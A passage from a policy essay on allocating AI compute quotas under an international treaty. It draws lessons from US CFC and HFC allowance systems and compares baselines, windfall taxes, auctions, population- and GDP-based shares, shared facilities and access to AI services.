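A compute treaty would give each state a limit, but companies own and run most AI chips, so each government would have to divide its limit among them. It could use a different rule from the treaty's. The United States might receive a quota based on past holdings and auction it to American companies. India might receive one based on population and give it all to the few companies that already had data centres. This historical baseline would shut out Indian start-ups even if the treaty had divided compute fairly among states.

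The United States has divided national limits among companies by past use for CFCs, for the HCFCs that partly replaced them, and for HFCs.

### CFC allowances by 1986 share

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the American rule for CFCs in August 1988. Each company that had made or imported CFCs in 1986 received the same share of the national limit as it had had of that year's total. The FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), written by economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, lists the results:

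| Company | Allowance (million kg a year) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Du Pont | 139.4 | 45.9% |
| Allied-Signal | 74.0 | 24.4% |
| Pennwalt | 38.2 | 12.6% |
| Kaiser Chemical | 27.6 | 9.1% |
| Racon | 13.5 | 4.4% |
| Eight importers together | 11.0 | 3.6% |

The ozone treaty limited both production and consumption, so the EPA issued separate *allowances*, or permits, for each. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), a later rule, explains how they worked. A producer used one production allowance and one consumption allowance for every kilogram it made, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. A company with 20 production allowances and 15 consumption allowances could therefore make 15 kg. If it exported 5 kg, it got 5 consumption allowances back and could make 5 kg more.

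Allowances belonged to the company, not to a particular factory, so a producer could close one plant and run another at full capacity. Companies could also trade allowances. Under the 1992 rule, a seller gave up an extra 1% with each sale, so every trade slightly reduced the national total. EPA (1987) proposed to treat each kilogram over a company's allowances as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $25,000.

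A company that had not made or imported CFCs in 1986 received no allowances and had to buy them from the thirteen that had. The EPA chose this system because it was simple, efficient and clearly lawful, according to the rule quoted in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Hembra, 1989), testimony to Congress from its audit office. The EPA admitted that the free allowances could bring "substantial windfalls" to a few producers.

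### Why a free allowance is worth money

A cap makes the capped product scarce, which raises its price. Suppose computing costs $10 a unit to supply, including a normal profit, and the price that buyers will pay depends on how much is for sale:

price = 20 − (units sold ÷ 10)

Without a cap, companies sell 100 units at $10. If the government caps sales at 50 units, the price rises to $15. Each unit still costs $10 to supply, so the right to sell one is worth $5.

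A company that used to sell 40 units receives 20 free allowances. If it uses them all, it makes an extra profit of $100. If it uses only 10 and sells the rest to a competitor at $5 each, it makes $50 from customers and $50 from the competitor. It could also leave the business and sell all its allowances for $100 a year. As the FTC economists pointed out about CFCs, a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have got by selling it. Customers therefore pay $15 whether the government gives the allowances away or auctions them, and the only difference is who receives the $250 that the 50 allowances are worth.

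The FTC economists added that the windfall may shrink or disappear if companies have equipment they cannot use for anything else. This matters for AI chips. If $8 of the $10 cost of each unit pays for chips and $2 for electricity and other running costs, a company that has already bought chips for 40 units can now run only half of them. It takes in $300, spends $40 on running costs and has $320 of chips to pay for, so it loses $60 even with its free allowances. When those chips wear out, it buys only enough for 20 units and makes its extra $100. Free allowances might therefore be reasonable compensation for the first few years of a cap, but after that they are a windfall.

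### The windfall and the 1989 tax

The EPA first estimated that CFC and halon producers would gain between $2 billion and $5.7 billion by 2000. By August 1988 it had raised its estimate to $7.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Du Pont's share, in proportion to its CFC allowances, would have been about $3.3 billion. A Du Pont manager said the company expected no windfall and that taking money from producers would slow their work on substitutes.

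The EPA worried, on the contrary, that companies holding allowances would delay substitutes. Higher CFC prices would encourage users to switch, but the companies best placed to invent replacements held the allowances, and a good replacement would make those allowances worthless. The FTC economists agreed, though they expected competition to limit the delay. They rejected Du Pont's argument because a company can borrow to develop a profitable product and doesn't need a windfall.

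They recommended an auction. The EPA had considered one, along with a fee on free allowances, but doubted it had the legal power for either. American agencies may charge for the services they provide, but only Congress can levy taxes, and a charge set to capture a windfall might count as a tax. The Department of Justice thought an auction would be lawful. Hembra warned that if a court later struck it down, the United States could breach the treaty, and suggested that Congress settle the matter.

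Congress did so in 1989 with a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. The tax began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, about twice the product's price, according to ILSR, an American research group. The basic rate was $3.35 a pound by 1993 and rose by another dollar in each of the next two years, according to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an article for the American tax authority. The tax raised $757 million in 1993, $612 million in 1994 and $515 million in 1995. These receipts are not directly comparable with the EPA's estimate of the windfall, because by then the tax covered 20 chemicals, several of which were not in the 1987 treaty.

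Boroshok explains that limits on production would have raised prices with or without the tax, and that the tax captured revenue that would otherwise have gone to producers. The computing example shows how this works:

| Tax per unit | Price | Units sold | Value of an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15 | 50 | $5 |
| $3 | $15 | 50 | $2 |
| $5 | $15 | 50 | $0 |
| $7 | $17 | 30 | $0 |

A tax of up to $5 comes entirely out of the windfall, so customers pay no more than before. A higher tax makes customers buy less than the cap allows, so the allowances lose all their value.

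The American tax may well have gone that far. In *Tax Tools for Protecting the Atmosphere*, Hoerner credits it with helping to cut production well below the treaty's limits. Between 1993 and 1995, sales and use of the taxed chemicals fell from 375 million to 135 million pounds. But Boroshok also credits the Clean Air Act of 1990, which required CFC production to end by 1996, and the arrival of substitutes. It is therefore uncertain how much of the windfall producers kept, especially for the months between July 1989, when the limits began, and the start of the tax.

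A tax on AI compute would be easier to set at the right level if allowances were tradable, because their market price would show how much of the windfall remained. Congress could also copy the *floor stocks* tax, which applied to chemicals already in warehouses each time the rate went up. Without it, companies could have avoided each increase by buying early.

### HFC allowances since 2022

The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020 requires the United States to reduce HFCs by 85% by 2036. The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, the rule that set up the system, again uses free, transferable allowances for producers and importers. AHRI's *Summary* (2023), from a trade association for makers of air conditioners and heaters, gives the method for the general pool:

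company's share = average of its three highest years in 2011–19 ÷ sum of all companies' averages

Using each company's best three years helps those that grew during the period. Suppose one importer brought in 10 units every year, while another started in 2017 and imported 10, 20 and then 30. Their best-three-year averages are 10 and 20, so the newer company gets two-thirds of the allowances. An average over all nine years would have given it 40%. The baseline years had all ended before Congress passed the Act, so companies could not inflate their figures in response. Companies also had to be active in 2020, which kept allowances from going to businesses that had already left the market.

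The EPA reserved 7.5 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a little under 3% of the 2022 total, for new importers and some other companies that the formula missed. Each new importer could get at most 0.2 million tonnes and could not share owners with a company that already had allowances. The ownership rule stopped incumbents from setting up subsidiaries to claim a second share.

Companies that break HFC rules can lose allowances, and most of the revoked allowances have gone to other incumbents. PolicyRisk's *EPA Caps HFCs for 2026 to Save the Planet, Business as Usual* reports that the EPA redistributed about 1.07 million tonnes of revoked allowances for 2026 among existing holders according to market share. The EPA could have added them to a reserve for newcomers instead.

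Several companies challenged the system in court. In June 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a ban on disposable HFC cylinders and a QR-code tracking system because the Act did not authorise them, but it left the allowances in place. In August 2025 the same court rejected two challenges to the way the EPA allocates allowances from 2024 onward. IGas, an importer, had argued that the EPA should have counted 2020 as a possible baseline year. Choice Refrigerants had argued that Congress gave the EPA so much freedom to decide who gets allowances that it handed over its own power to make law.

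An earlier case over HCFCs had the opposite outcome. In 2008 the EPA approved permanent trades in which companies converted allowances for one gas into allowances for another, and in 2009 it issued new baselines that left out those trades. The appeals court overturned that part of the rule in 2010. The EPA's 2013 rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, describes how the agency then had to revise the company baselines for two HCFCs.

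The cases suggest that American courts will let a regulator choose the baseline years but will protect companies that have traded in reliance on the result. A government that wanted to change the shares later would do well to put an expiry date on them from the start. Otherwise each holder will have both a legal and a financial claim to defend. Joskow and Schmalensee describe how valuable permits attract lobbying even before anyone receives them. In the American acid rain programme, people expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year.

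### A cloud company, a laboratory and a start-up

The companies that made CFCs in 1986 were easy to identify. With AI, one company often owns the chips and another uses them, so the government has to decide which of them gets credit for the past use.

Suppose a country has 110 units of AI compute, where a unit is 1,000 H100-equivalents. A cloud company owns 100 units. It uses 38 itself and rents 60 to an AI laboratory and 2 to a start-up. The laboratory also owns 10 units. The treaty halves the country's total to 55, and the government gives out free allowances in proportion to either ownership or use:

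| Company | Units owned | Units used | Allowances by ownership | Allowances by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100 | 38 | 50 | 19 |
| Laboratory | 10 | 70 | 5 | 35 |
| Start-up | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If scarcity makes the right to run one H100-equivalent worth $2,000 a year, each allowance is worth $2 million a year. Under an ownership baseline, the cloud company receives allowances worth $100 million a year and the laboratory receives $10 million worth. Under a user baseline, the cloud company receives $38 million worth and the laboratory $70 million.

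Under the ownership baseline, the laboratory must pay the cloud company another $60 million a year to keep using 35 units, either by buying allowances or through higher rent. Under the user baseline, it already has the allowances and needs only to rent 25 units of chips. The cloud company has 55 units idle, so it cannot charge much for them. The laboratory could end up running the same 35 units in both cases, since allowances tend to go to whoever will pay most for them, but the baseline determines which company profits from the cap.

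The choice of baseline may also decide who can compete. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google, which has its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. If allowances were based on chip ownership, Google could refuse to let Anthropic use Google's allowances, even if Anthropic offered more than they were worth to Google aside from the benefit of holding back a competitor.

The FTC economists feared similar behaviour in the CFC market, where a few companies held nearly all the permits. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The index for CFCs was 2,958, the same as for a market of about 3.4 equal companies. For the five leading AI developers, counting only the compute they use, it would be about 2,200, or 4.5 equal companies. That is less concentrated than the CFC market, but one large holder could still affect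 the price by withholding allowances. The economists suggested that the EPA keep the right to take unused permits from hoarders and give them to others.

The start-up gets almost nothing under either baseline. To use 10 units the following year, it has to buy 10 allowances for $20 million under the ownership rule, or 9 for $18 million under the user rule. The laboratory gets all 35 of its allowances free under the user rule but has to buy most of what it needs under the ownership rule. If the government instead reserves a tenth of the total, 5.5 units, for new companies and divides the rest by use, the start-up gets 0.9 units from the baseline and up to 5.5 from the reserve, so it has to buy as few as 3.6.

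A reserve as small as the one for HFCs would do little for new AI companies. If the United States had to halve its end-2025 total of 14.4 million H100-equivalents, a 3% reserve would be about 216,000. SpaceXAI, whose predecessor xAI was founded in 2023, was using 615,000 by the end of 2025. Accommodating one such company would have required a reserve of about 9% of the national quota. The government would also need to distinguish serious newcomers from companies that only wanted allowances to resell. It could require companies to use their reserve allowances rather than sell them, at least for the first few years.

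### Tradable allowances for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a cap-and-trade system for companies that run AI models on a large scale. It is meant to save energy and help smaller companies, not to slow down dangerous AI. The cap covers running finished models for customers (*inference*) but not training, because they fear that limiting training would hurt research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers, so roughly half of that compute would fall outside the cap.

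They compare two ways of giving out free allowances. One is grandfathering, at a percentage of past use that falls over time. The other, *benchmarking*, multiplies a company's current output by a standard amount of pollution or energy per unit of output:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

In a carbon market, the output might be tonnes of steel, and the benchmark might be the emissions of an efficient steelworks. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a government can raise it to reward clean electricity or lower it to punish violations. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi measure output in operations and set the benchmark in watts per operation.

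If two laboratories each perform 100 operations, but the efficient one uses 80 units of power and the wasteful one 120, grandfathering at 90% gives them 72 and 108 allowances. The laboratory that has already saved power has to cut by the same percentage as the one that has not. A benchmark at 90% of the average gives each of them 90 allowances, so the efficient laboratory has 10 to sell and the wasteful one is 30 short. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking mainly because it rewards earlier savings in this way. It would also have answered the American complaint that the 1986 CFC baseline gave no credit for an early ban on spray cans.

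Their version measures output in operations, but customers want answers, and a better algorithm produces the same answer with fewer operations. If a laboratory halves the operations per answer, its measured output and allowances also halve. The formula rewards efficient chips but not efficient models, although Bornstein and Bedi hold up the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example because its models needed less computation. Counting answers or words would avoid this, but companies could then earn allowances by producing longer answers.

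Benchmarking also fits badly with a fixed national quota. If every company doubles its operations, the formula doubles the total number of allowances. To stay within a treaty limit, the government would have to scale them all down:

allowances = national quota × own result from the formula ÷ sum of all results

If every company has the same benchmark and assistance factor, the two cancel out, and each company gets allowances in proportion to its share of all operations performed. This is a user baseline that the government updates every year. It treats growing companies better than a fixed baseline would, but each extra operation this year brings more allowances next year, so companies have a reason to run more computing than they need.

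Bornstein and Bedi reject giving every company an equal allowance because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn many of them away. They also reject selling the allowances, since companies might move abroad to avoid the cost. This objection to selling would be weaker under a treaty that capped compute in every country where the companies could move.

#### The numerical test

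Bornstein and Bedi test their system with a model of a single company. More computing improves its AI, but each additional operation helps less than the last. If *x* is the number of operations, *a* the cost of each, and *k* a number that describes how quickly the AI's errors fall as computing increases, the company chooses *x* to maximise:

benefit = −*x*^−*k* − *ax*

Without a cap, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). With tradable allowances at a price *b*, every operation costs *a* + *b*, because the company could have sold the allowance instead. The best choice falls to (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

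For example, if *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1, the company performs 10 operations without a cap and about 3 with one. If it has free allowances for 10 operations, it sells the other 7, and its benefit rises from −0.20 to +0.34. It gains as long as it gets free allowances for more than about 4.6 operations, less than half of what it used without a cap. Bornstein and Bedi's simulations vary the cost of computing and the number of allowances. In all of them, companies compute less, and those with enough free allowances gain.

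The formula for a company's best choice does not include its free allocation, so a company with 10 free allowances and a company with none would both perform 3 operations. Only their profits would differ. The FTC economists reasoned the same way about CFCs.

But the result depends on the price *b*, which the model takes as given. If every company were like this one and had allowances for 10 operations, they would all want to sell and none would buy. The price would fall to zero and each company would return to 10 operations. The test therefore shows that companies compute less when computing costs more. To keep the price above zero, the government would have to issue fewer allowances than companies want to use, and then they could not all gain by selling.

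### Permits for large training runs

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article published by the World Economic Forum in 2026, proposes permits for the part of AI development that Bornstein and Bedi leave out. A regulator would define which training runs were high-stakes, mainly by the amount of computing they used, and cap the total computing for all such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run, in an amount that depended on how risky it was:

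permits needed = computing used × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier. Suppose two laboratories each plan a run of 100 units of compute. One has strong security and safeguards and gets a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs 50 permits. The other gets a multiplier of 1.5 and needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the second laboratory could save up to $100 million by becoming as safe as the first. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

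Christoph's system needs no baseline if the regulator auctions all the permits, since existing laboratories would have to buy them like everyone else. The proposal counts on auction revenue, part of which would pay for AI safety evaluation in countries that lack it. The start-up in the earlier example would need no permits until it began a high-stakes run, when it would have to bid against much richer companies. A cap on all chips would affect it from its first day. The FTC economists saw no problem with large companies outbidding small ones for CFC permits, as long as they did it to make better use of the permits and not to keep competitors out. An AI regulator could find those motives hard to tell apart, and might limit how many permits one company could hold.

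Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a large run to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. The EU carbon market also started with too many permits, and prices crashed before regulators tightened the cap. Emissions then fell to roughly 47% below their starting level.

The multiplier could also cause a country to exceed a treaty limit set in operations. If the country issues 200 permits and every laboratory has a multiplier of 1, the laboratories can use 200 units of computing for large runs. If they all improve their safeguards and earn a multiplier of 0.5, the same permits allow 400 units. That may be a sensible reward if the runs are half as dangerous, but the government would have to issue fewer permits as the average multiplier fell, or persuade the other parties to accept its evaluators' judgement of risk.

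## Other rules for allocating compute

A treaty could base quotas on population or the size of each economy instead of past holdings, or divide the cap equally between the two leading powers. It could also auction permits. Another option is to replace national quotas by giving each state a share in a common data centre or a right to use other countries' AI.

### The same 100 units under six rules

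Suppose the cap is 20 million H100-equivalents, the world's total at the end of 2025, and the parties divide it into 100 units of 200,000 each:

| Rule | United States | China | EU | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present baseline | 72 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Present baseline with a minimum | 67.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 14 |
| US–China parity | 41 | 41 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Contraction and convergence, midpoint | 38 | 13.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 34 |
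| Shares by GDP | 26 | 17 | 18 | 4 | 35 |
| Equal shares per person | 4 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 56 |

The present shares are based on which country received the chips. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's customs data. For the EU, Europe 2031 assumes about 5%, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gives slightly less. The 1 unit for India is an assumption, and the rest of the world gets the remainder. The population shares are rounded United Nations estimates for 2026, and the GDP shares are rounded International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates for the same year at market exchange rates.

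The American quota ranges from 4 to 72 units, depending on the rule. The EU's stays close to 5 under every rule except the one based on GDP, because Europe's share of the world's chips happens to match its share of the world's population.

### Equal shares per person

In 1991 two Indian environmentalists, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, argued that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Their case for dividing emission rights by population can be put in three steps:

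1. Nobody made the atmosphere, and it can absorb only so much before everyone suffers.
2. Nobody therefore has a better claim than anyone else to use that capacity.
3. Each country should get emission rights in proportion to its population.

The first premise is false of AI chips, which companies design, make and sell. It better fits the risk that a compute cap permits, since nobody made or bought that risk and a disaster would also harm people who own no chips. But a chip is a poor measure of risk, because 10,000 chips translating documents are much less dangerous than 10,000 chips training a new model, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Equal numbers of chips also would not bring equal benefits, because a chip in Texas can serve a user in Lagos, while people have to heat their own homes.

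Capita's *The New Commons* offers a different argument for common ownership. If self-improving machines create the wealth of the future in ways nobody fully directs, then no person or company can justly own it. This argument is about income, and it is weaker while engineers and chip factories still do much of the work of creating that wealth. Both arguments give people a better claim to the money a cap generates than to the chips.

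Equal shares would leave the United States with 800,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. India would get 18 times its baseline quota but would have to buy about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, for roughly $100 billion, to fill it. More than 13 million H100-equivalents in the United States would stand idle. Without trade, the world would use far less compute than the cap allowed, and the United States would have a strong reason to stay out.

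The rule is at least hard to manipulate. No government can raise its population much before a treaty, and the parties could base quotas on population in a fixed year so that later growth would bring no extra quota.

### Shares by GDP

Allocating compute in proportion to GDP would give more of it to countries with more economic activity for it to support. The IMF similarly gives GDP half the weight in the formula for its members' financial quotas, which largely determine their votes.

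The United States would still have the largest quota, but it would be 64% smaller than under a baseline. The EU's quota would more than triple, while India would gain only 3 units. China would have a larger quota than the United States if the parties adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries when comparing currencies. The shares would then be roughly 15 for the United States, 20 for China, 14 for the EU, 9 for India and 42 for everyone else.

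Poor countries could object that a GDP-based quota holds them back because they are poor. The quota could also reinforce itself if AI speeds up growth. If the American economy grew 85% a year for three years, as fast as in Plan A's story, and the rest of the world grew 20% a year, the American share of world GDP would rise from 26% to 56%, and a quota linked to current GDP would rise with it. Basing shares on a single year's GDP would avoid this, but would give latecomers no credit for catching up.

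### Parity between the United States and China

Parity gives two rivals equal quotas for the sake of security, so that neither has the means to dominate the other. Britain and the United States accepted equal battleship limits in 1922 for the same reason. In the table, the United States and China split their combined 82 units equally, and everyone else keeps 18. China's quota quadruples and the American quota falls by 43%.

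One practical reason to treat these two countries differently from the rest is that a treaty meant to stop a race has to satisfy the states in it. Poleg calculates in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, that the two account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

The cut would affect American companies immediately, but China would need a long time to fill its half without American chips. Its 41 units are about four times what it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

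China could reasonably ask to count allied compute on the American side, as Soviet negotiators did with British and French nuclear missiles. The United States and the EU would together have 46 units to China's 41, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues urge democracies to use a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If allied compute were counted that way, European governments would have to negotiate with the United States for part of the American half.

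India would have the most to complain about. It has more people than China but would get one forty-first of China's quota, only because China is the more dangerous rival to the United States.

### A present baseline with a guaranteed minimum

A minimum quota would ensure that every country had enough compute for hospitals, schools and other public services, however much the incumbents kept. The ozone treaty's allowance of 0.3 kg per person for developing countries had a similar purpose.

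The minimum in the table is a quarter of what each participant would get if compute were divided equally per person. India gets 4.5 units and the rest of the world gets 14, both more than their baselines. The other 81.5 units go to the United States, China and the EU in proportion to the 87 they have now, so each gets about 94% of its baseline. Treating the rest of the world as one participant understates their loss, because it counts Japan's chips toward Nigeria's minimum. If half of that group's people live in countries with almost no chips, those countries need 7 units of their own, and the United States, China and the EU each lose 11% instead of 6%.

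With a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, the minimum is one for every 1,660 people. Brazil could have about 128,000, three times its estimated holding in 2025.

India's 4.5 units are 900,000 H100-equivalents. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If H100s ran at a fifth of their peak 16-bit speed and demand were even through the day, ten queries a day for every Indian would need about 680,000 of them. By this rough calculation, the minimum would cover ordinary chatbots, but not a large training programme or AI agents that work for hours on one task and need many times more computing.

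This means incumbents give up little by accepting the minimum. India would have basic services but a low rank for as long as the treaty lasted. The rule also provides no basis for setting the minimum at a quarter of an equal share rather than half.

### Contraction and convergence

Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner in London, developed contraction and convergence for greenhouse gases in the 1990s. World emissions would contract to a safe level while national shares converged on equal shares per person. For compute, the shares would follow a formula in which the weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 by an agreed date:

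share = (1 − *w*) × present share + *w* × population share

| *w* | United States | China | EU | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 11.75 | 5 | 5.25 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 13.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 15.25 | 5 | 13.75 | 45 |
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 56 |

The rule gives incumbents time to adjust but no permanent claim. Bovens wanted something similar for emissions.

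If *w* rises by 0.1 a year for ten years under a fixed cap, the American quota falls by 6.8 units each year. In the first year this is a 9% cut, which owners could manage by not replacing some of the chips that wear out. In the tenth year the same 6.8 units are 63% of the remaining quota, and owners would have to switch off working chips. The parties could make the final cuts smaller by reducing the American quota by a constant percentage, about 25% a year, but the early cuts would then be much larger.

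With a growing cap, nobody has to give up chips. If the cap grew fourfold a year, as in Plan A, the American quota would still grow by 48% in the final year, even though the American share would fall from 10.8% to 4%. Convergence is therefore much easier under a limit on growth than under a freeze.

The weak point of the ten-year schedule is its timing, because India gains only 1.7 units a year. If the decisive advances in AI came three years in, India would have 6.1 units and the United States 51.6. Latecomers would also have to trust several future American governments to stay in the treaty until the largest transfers were due.

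A country can still gain quota under this rule by inflating its baseline, but less than if the baseline were permanent. The weight on present holdings averages one half over the ten years, so an extra chip bought before the count adds half as much quota over that period and none afterwards.

### Auctions and dividends

An auction needs no historical baseline. A regulator offers permits for a fixed period, say a year, and raises the price until bidders want no more permits than the cap allows. A start-up with money competes on the same terms as a company that has owned chips for years. But the largest American technology companies would win most of the permits in an international auction.

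The parties have to decide separately who receives the revenue. If the right to run one H100-equivalent costs $2,000 a year, the whole cap brings in $40 billion a year. If each government auctions a quota based on present holdings, the American government receives $28.8 billion and India's receives $0.4 billion. If an international body holds a single auction and divides the money among countries by population, the United States receives $1.6 billion and India $7.2 billion, or about $5 for each Indian. American companies might use the same chips in both cases.

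Under Plan A, governments auction the permits and use the proceeds for a citizens' dividend, as Buteau explains. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the plan as sending most of the permit fees "to all American adults", starting at $45,000 each in 2032. For about 270 million adults, that comes to $12 trillion a year. This is consistent with the plan's other numbers, since quadrupling the American robot stock to 80 million takes 60 million new permits, which would also raise $12 trillion at $200,000 each. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, expects robot permits to cost more than $200,000.

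Astral Codex Ten gives different amounts, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and explains that the plan pegs the dividend to compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of the plan's authors, report that only 8% of Americans in the story still have jobs by 2036–37. Most people would therefore depend on the dividend and have a strong interest in keeping the national cap high. If permit prices did not change, reducing the American cap by a tenth in 2032 would cost every adult $4,500 a year. Because the dividend makes the cap popular with Americans, it could be harder for the United States to give up any of the cap to other countries.

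The plan would give non-Americans a smaller dividend, only because a larger one seemed implausible, according to *Job less utopia*, a forum discussion. A comment in *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* explains that the United States is the country able to tax the main AI laboratories, since they are located there, and that the prospects for American foreign aid are "unbelievably bleak".

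Other governments could collect some of the money themselves. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose *token taxes*, surcharges on the use of AI models at the point of sale. If an Indian company pays $100 to use a model that runs in Texas and India's surcharge is 5%, the Indian government gets $5 without owning any chips. But if only India had such a tax, AI companies could sell their scarce computing elsewhere, and Indian customers would probably bear most of the cost. If many countries charged the same tax, more of it would come from the owners of the quotas.

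Another option is a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies. Addis Fortune (2025) suggests a modest charge on their profits or computing to finance an international dividend fund, which would pay the countries that automation hurts most. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for setting up a global dividend system before AI can do most economically valuable work. A fund financed this way would still need the American government's consent, because most of the companies are American.

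### Buying and selling quotas

If quotas can be traded, the countries that receive them need not be the ones that use them. Suppose the parties divide the cap equally per person, and American companies want to keep using 72 units. They have 4 and must buy 68. At $2,000 a year per H100-equivalent, each unit costs $400 million a year, and the purchase costs $27.2 billion a year. Americans would pay the same net amount if the quotas were auctioned worldwide and the proceeds were divided equally per person.

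The bill is about 4% of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. At that price, equal shares would cost the United States some money but would hardly reduce its AI. A tighter cap would raise permit prices. At $20,000 per permit, the bill would be $272 billion, and Congress would be voting on a very large transfer to China, India and other countries.

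Governments sell quotas in some markets. In 2009 Ukraine and the Czech Republic sold Japan surplus emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Japan could not use those allowances against them. But a country that buys compute quotas might be able to use the compute against the seller if, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue, AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power.

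A government that sees compute in this way will sell only if:

price > value of its own use + harm from the buyer's use

For instance, American companies might offer $400 million for a unit that is worth $150 million to Chinese companies. Both sides would normally gain from the sale. But if Beijing thinks the extra American computing does $300 million of damage to its security, it would need more than $450 million, so it refuses. India might fear American compute much less and accept the same offer. An American company would also be wary of building a data centre that depended on China renewing a permit every year.

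The initial division therefore matters most between rivals, because trade is least likely to correct it there. Among friendly states, it mainly determines who pays whom. The parties could also bar any state from buying more than a certain share of the cap, which would protect smaller powers from American dominance but lower the price they could get for their quotas.

### A shared facility

States could also own computing capacity together, as they once owned satellites. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide communications system. Comsat, the American member, began with 61% of the shares. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, each member's share followed its use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The American share had fallen to around a fifth by the late 1990s, and the members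 privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Intelsat's founders initially gave the country with the technology a majority but did not make it permanent. Use-based shares resemble a user baseline that changes every year, but members had to pay for both their use and their investment, so generating pointless traffic would have been expensive.

Suppose every state gives up a tenth of its quota to create an AI facility of 10 units, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The chips cost about $60 billion. A member with a 5% share pays $3 billion and can use the whole facility for 18 days a year. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the facility could perform just over 10^27 operations in that time, which is roughly the scale that Bornstein and Bedi gave in early 2026 for training the best language models. If the member spent the same money on its own 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same number of operations would take a year.

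Time-sharing could therefore let up to 20 members carry out a very large training run each year. A leading AI programme also needs skilled people and a great deal of computing for experiments before the final run, but time-sharing would bring members much closer to one than separate small quotas would. Members worried about dangerous models could require a vote on each large run, which is an advantage over separate national data centres.

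Members of a shared facility would find it harder to share control than computing time. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. They argue that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. A country that hosted the facility could cut off its electricity but might be unable to make foreign operators run a particular job. The members would need rules on who could stop a run, inspect it or keep the resulting model.

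Satellites could carry many countries' calls without anyone giving up secrets, but governments would be much more reluctant to train military or intelligence models where other members could watch. The United States and China would probably keep most of their compute outside a shared facility, so it would supplement national quotas. It could replace them only if every state gave up its large data centres.

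### Access to AI instead of chips

Incumbents would find it easiest to offer AI services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sharing AI services from sharing resources, such as chips and data, and from sharing money. It notes that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so a promise of access may add little to what companies would sell anyway. Such a promise would add more under a cap, because scarce compute would raise prices and companies might serve their richest customers first.

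Whether access is fair compensation depends on what a state wants. A government that needs AI for clinics and tax offices gets nearly everything it wants from a guaranteed service at a fixed price, and it avoids the cost of data centres. Another government wants to train models on its own languages and laws, use AI in its armed forces, and keep the systems running during a dispute with the supplier. A subscription to an American model would let that government adapt the model to some extent, but would not give it secrecy or independence.

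Dennis and colleagues list technological self-determination as one of the three main reasons people give for sharing AI's benefits. An incumbent could make access to its AI conditional on following safety rules, but it could then also threaten to withdraw that access over a trade dispute.

Some terms would narrow the gap. The supplier could deliver a copy of the model to run on chips in the recipient's country, so that nobody could switch it off from abroad. This requires the recipient to have some quota already, and it makes theft or misuse of a powerful model more likely. The treaty could also give the recipient a larger chip quota automatically if the supplier broke its promise, but this helps only if the recipient can still buy chips during a dispute with the country that sells them.

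Sharing research would give such a state something else it lacks. The AI Futures Project expects the research published in Plan A to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. But public methods would be of little use to an Indian laboratory unless it could rent enough compute.

So access can replace chips for most poor countries in the near term, and Dennis and colleagues suggest starting immediately with low-risk help such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Access would be poor compensation for India or China. Money wouldn't fully compensate them either, because part of what they would give up is the ability to say no.

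### Four tests

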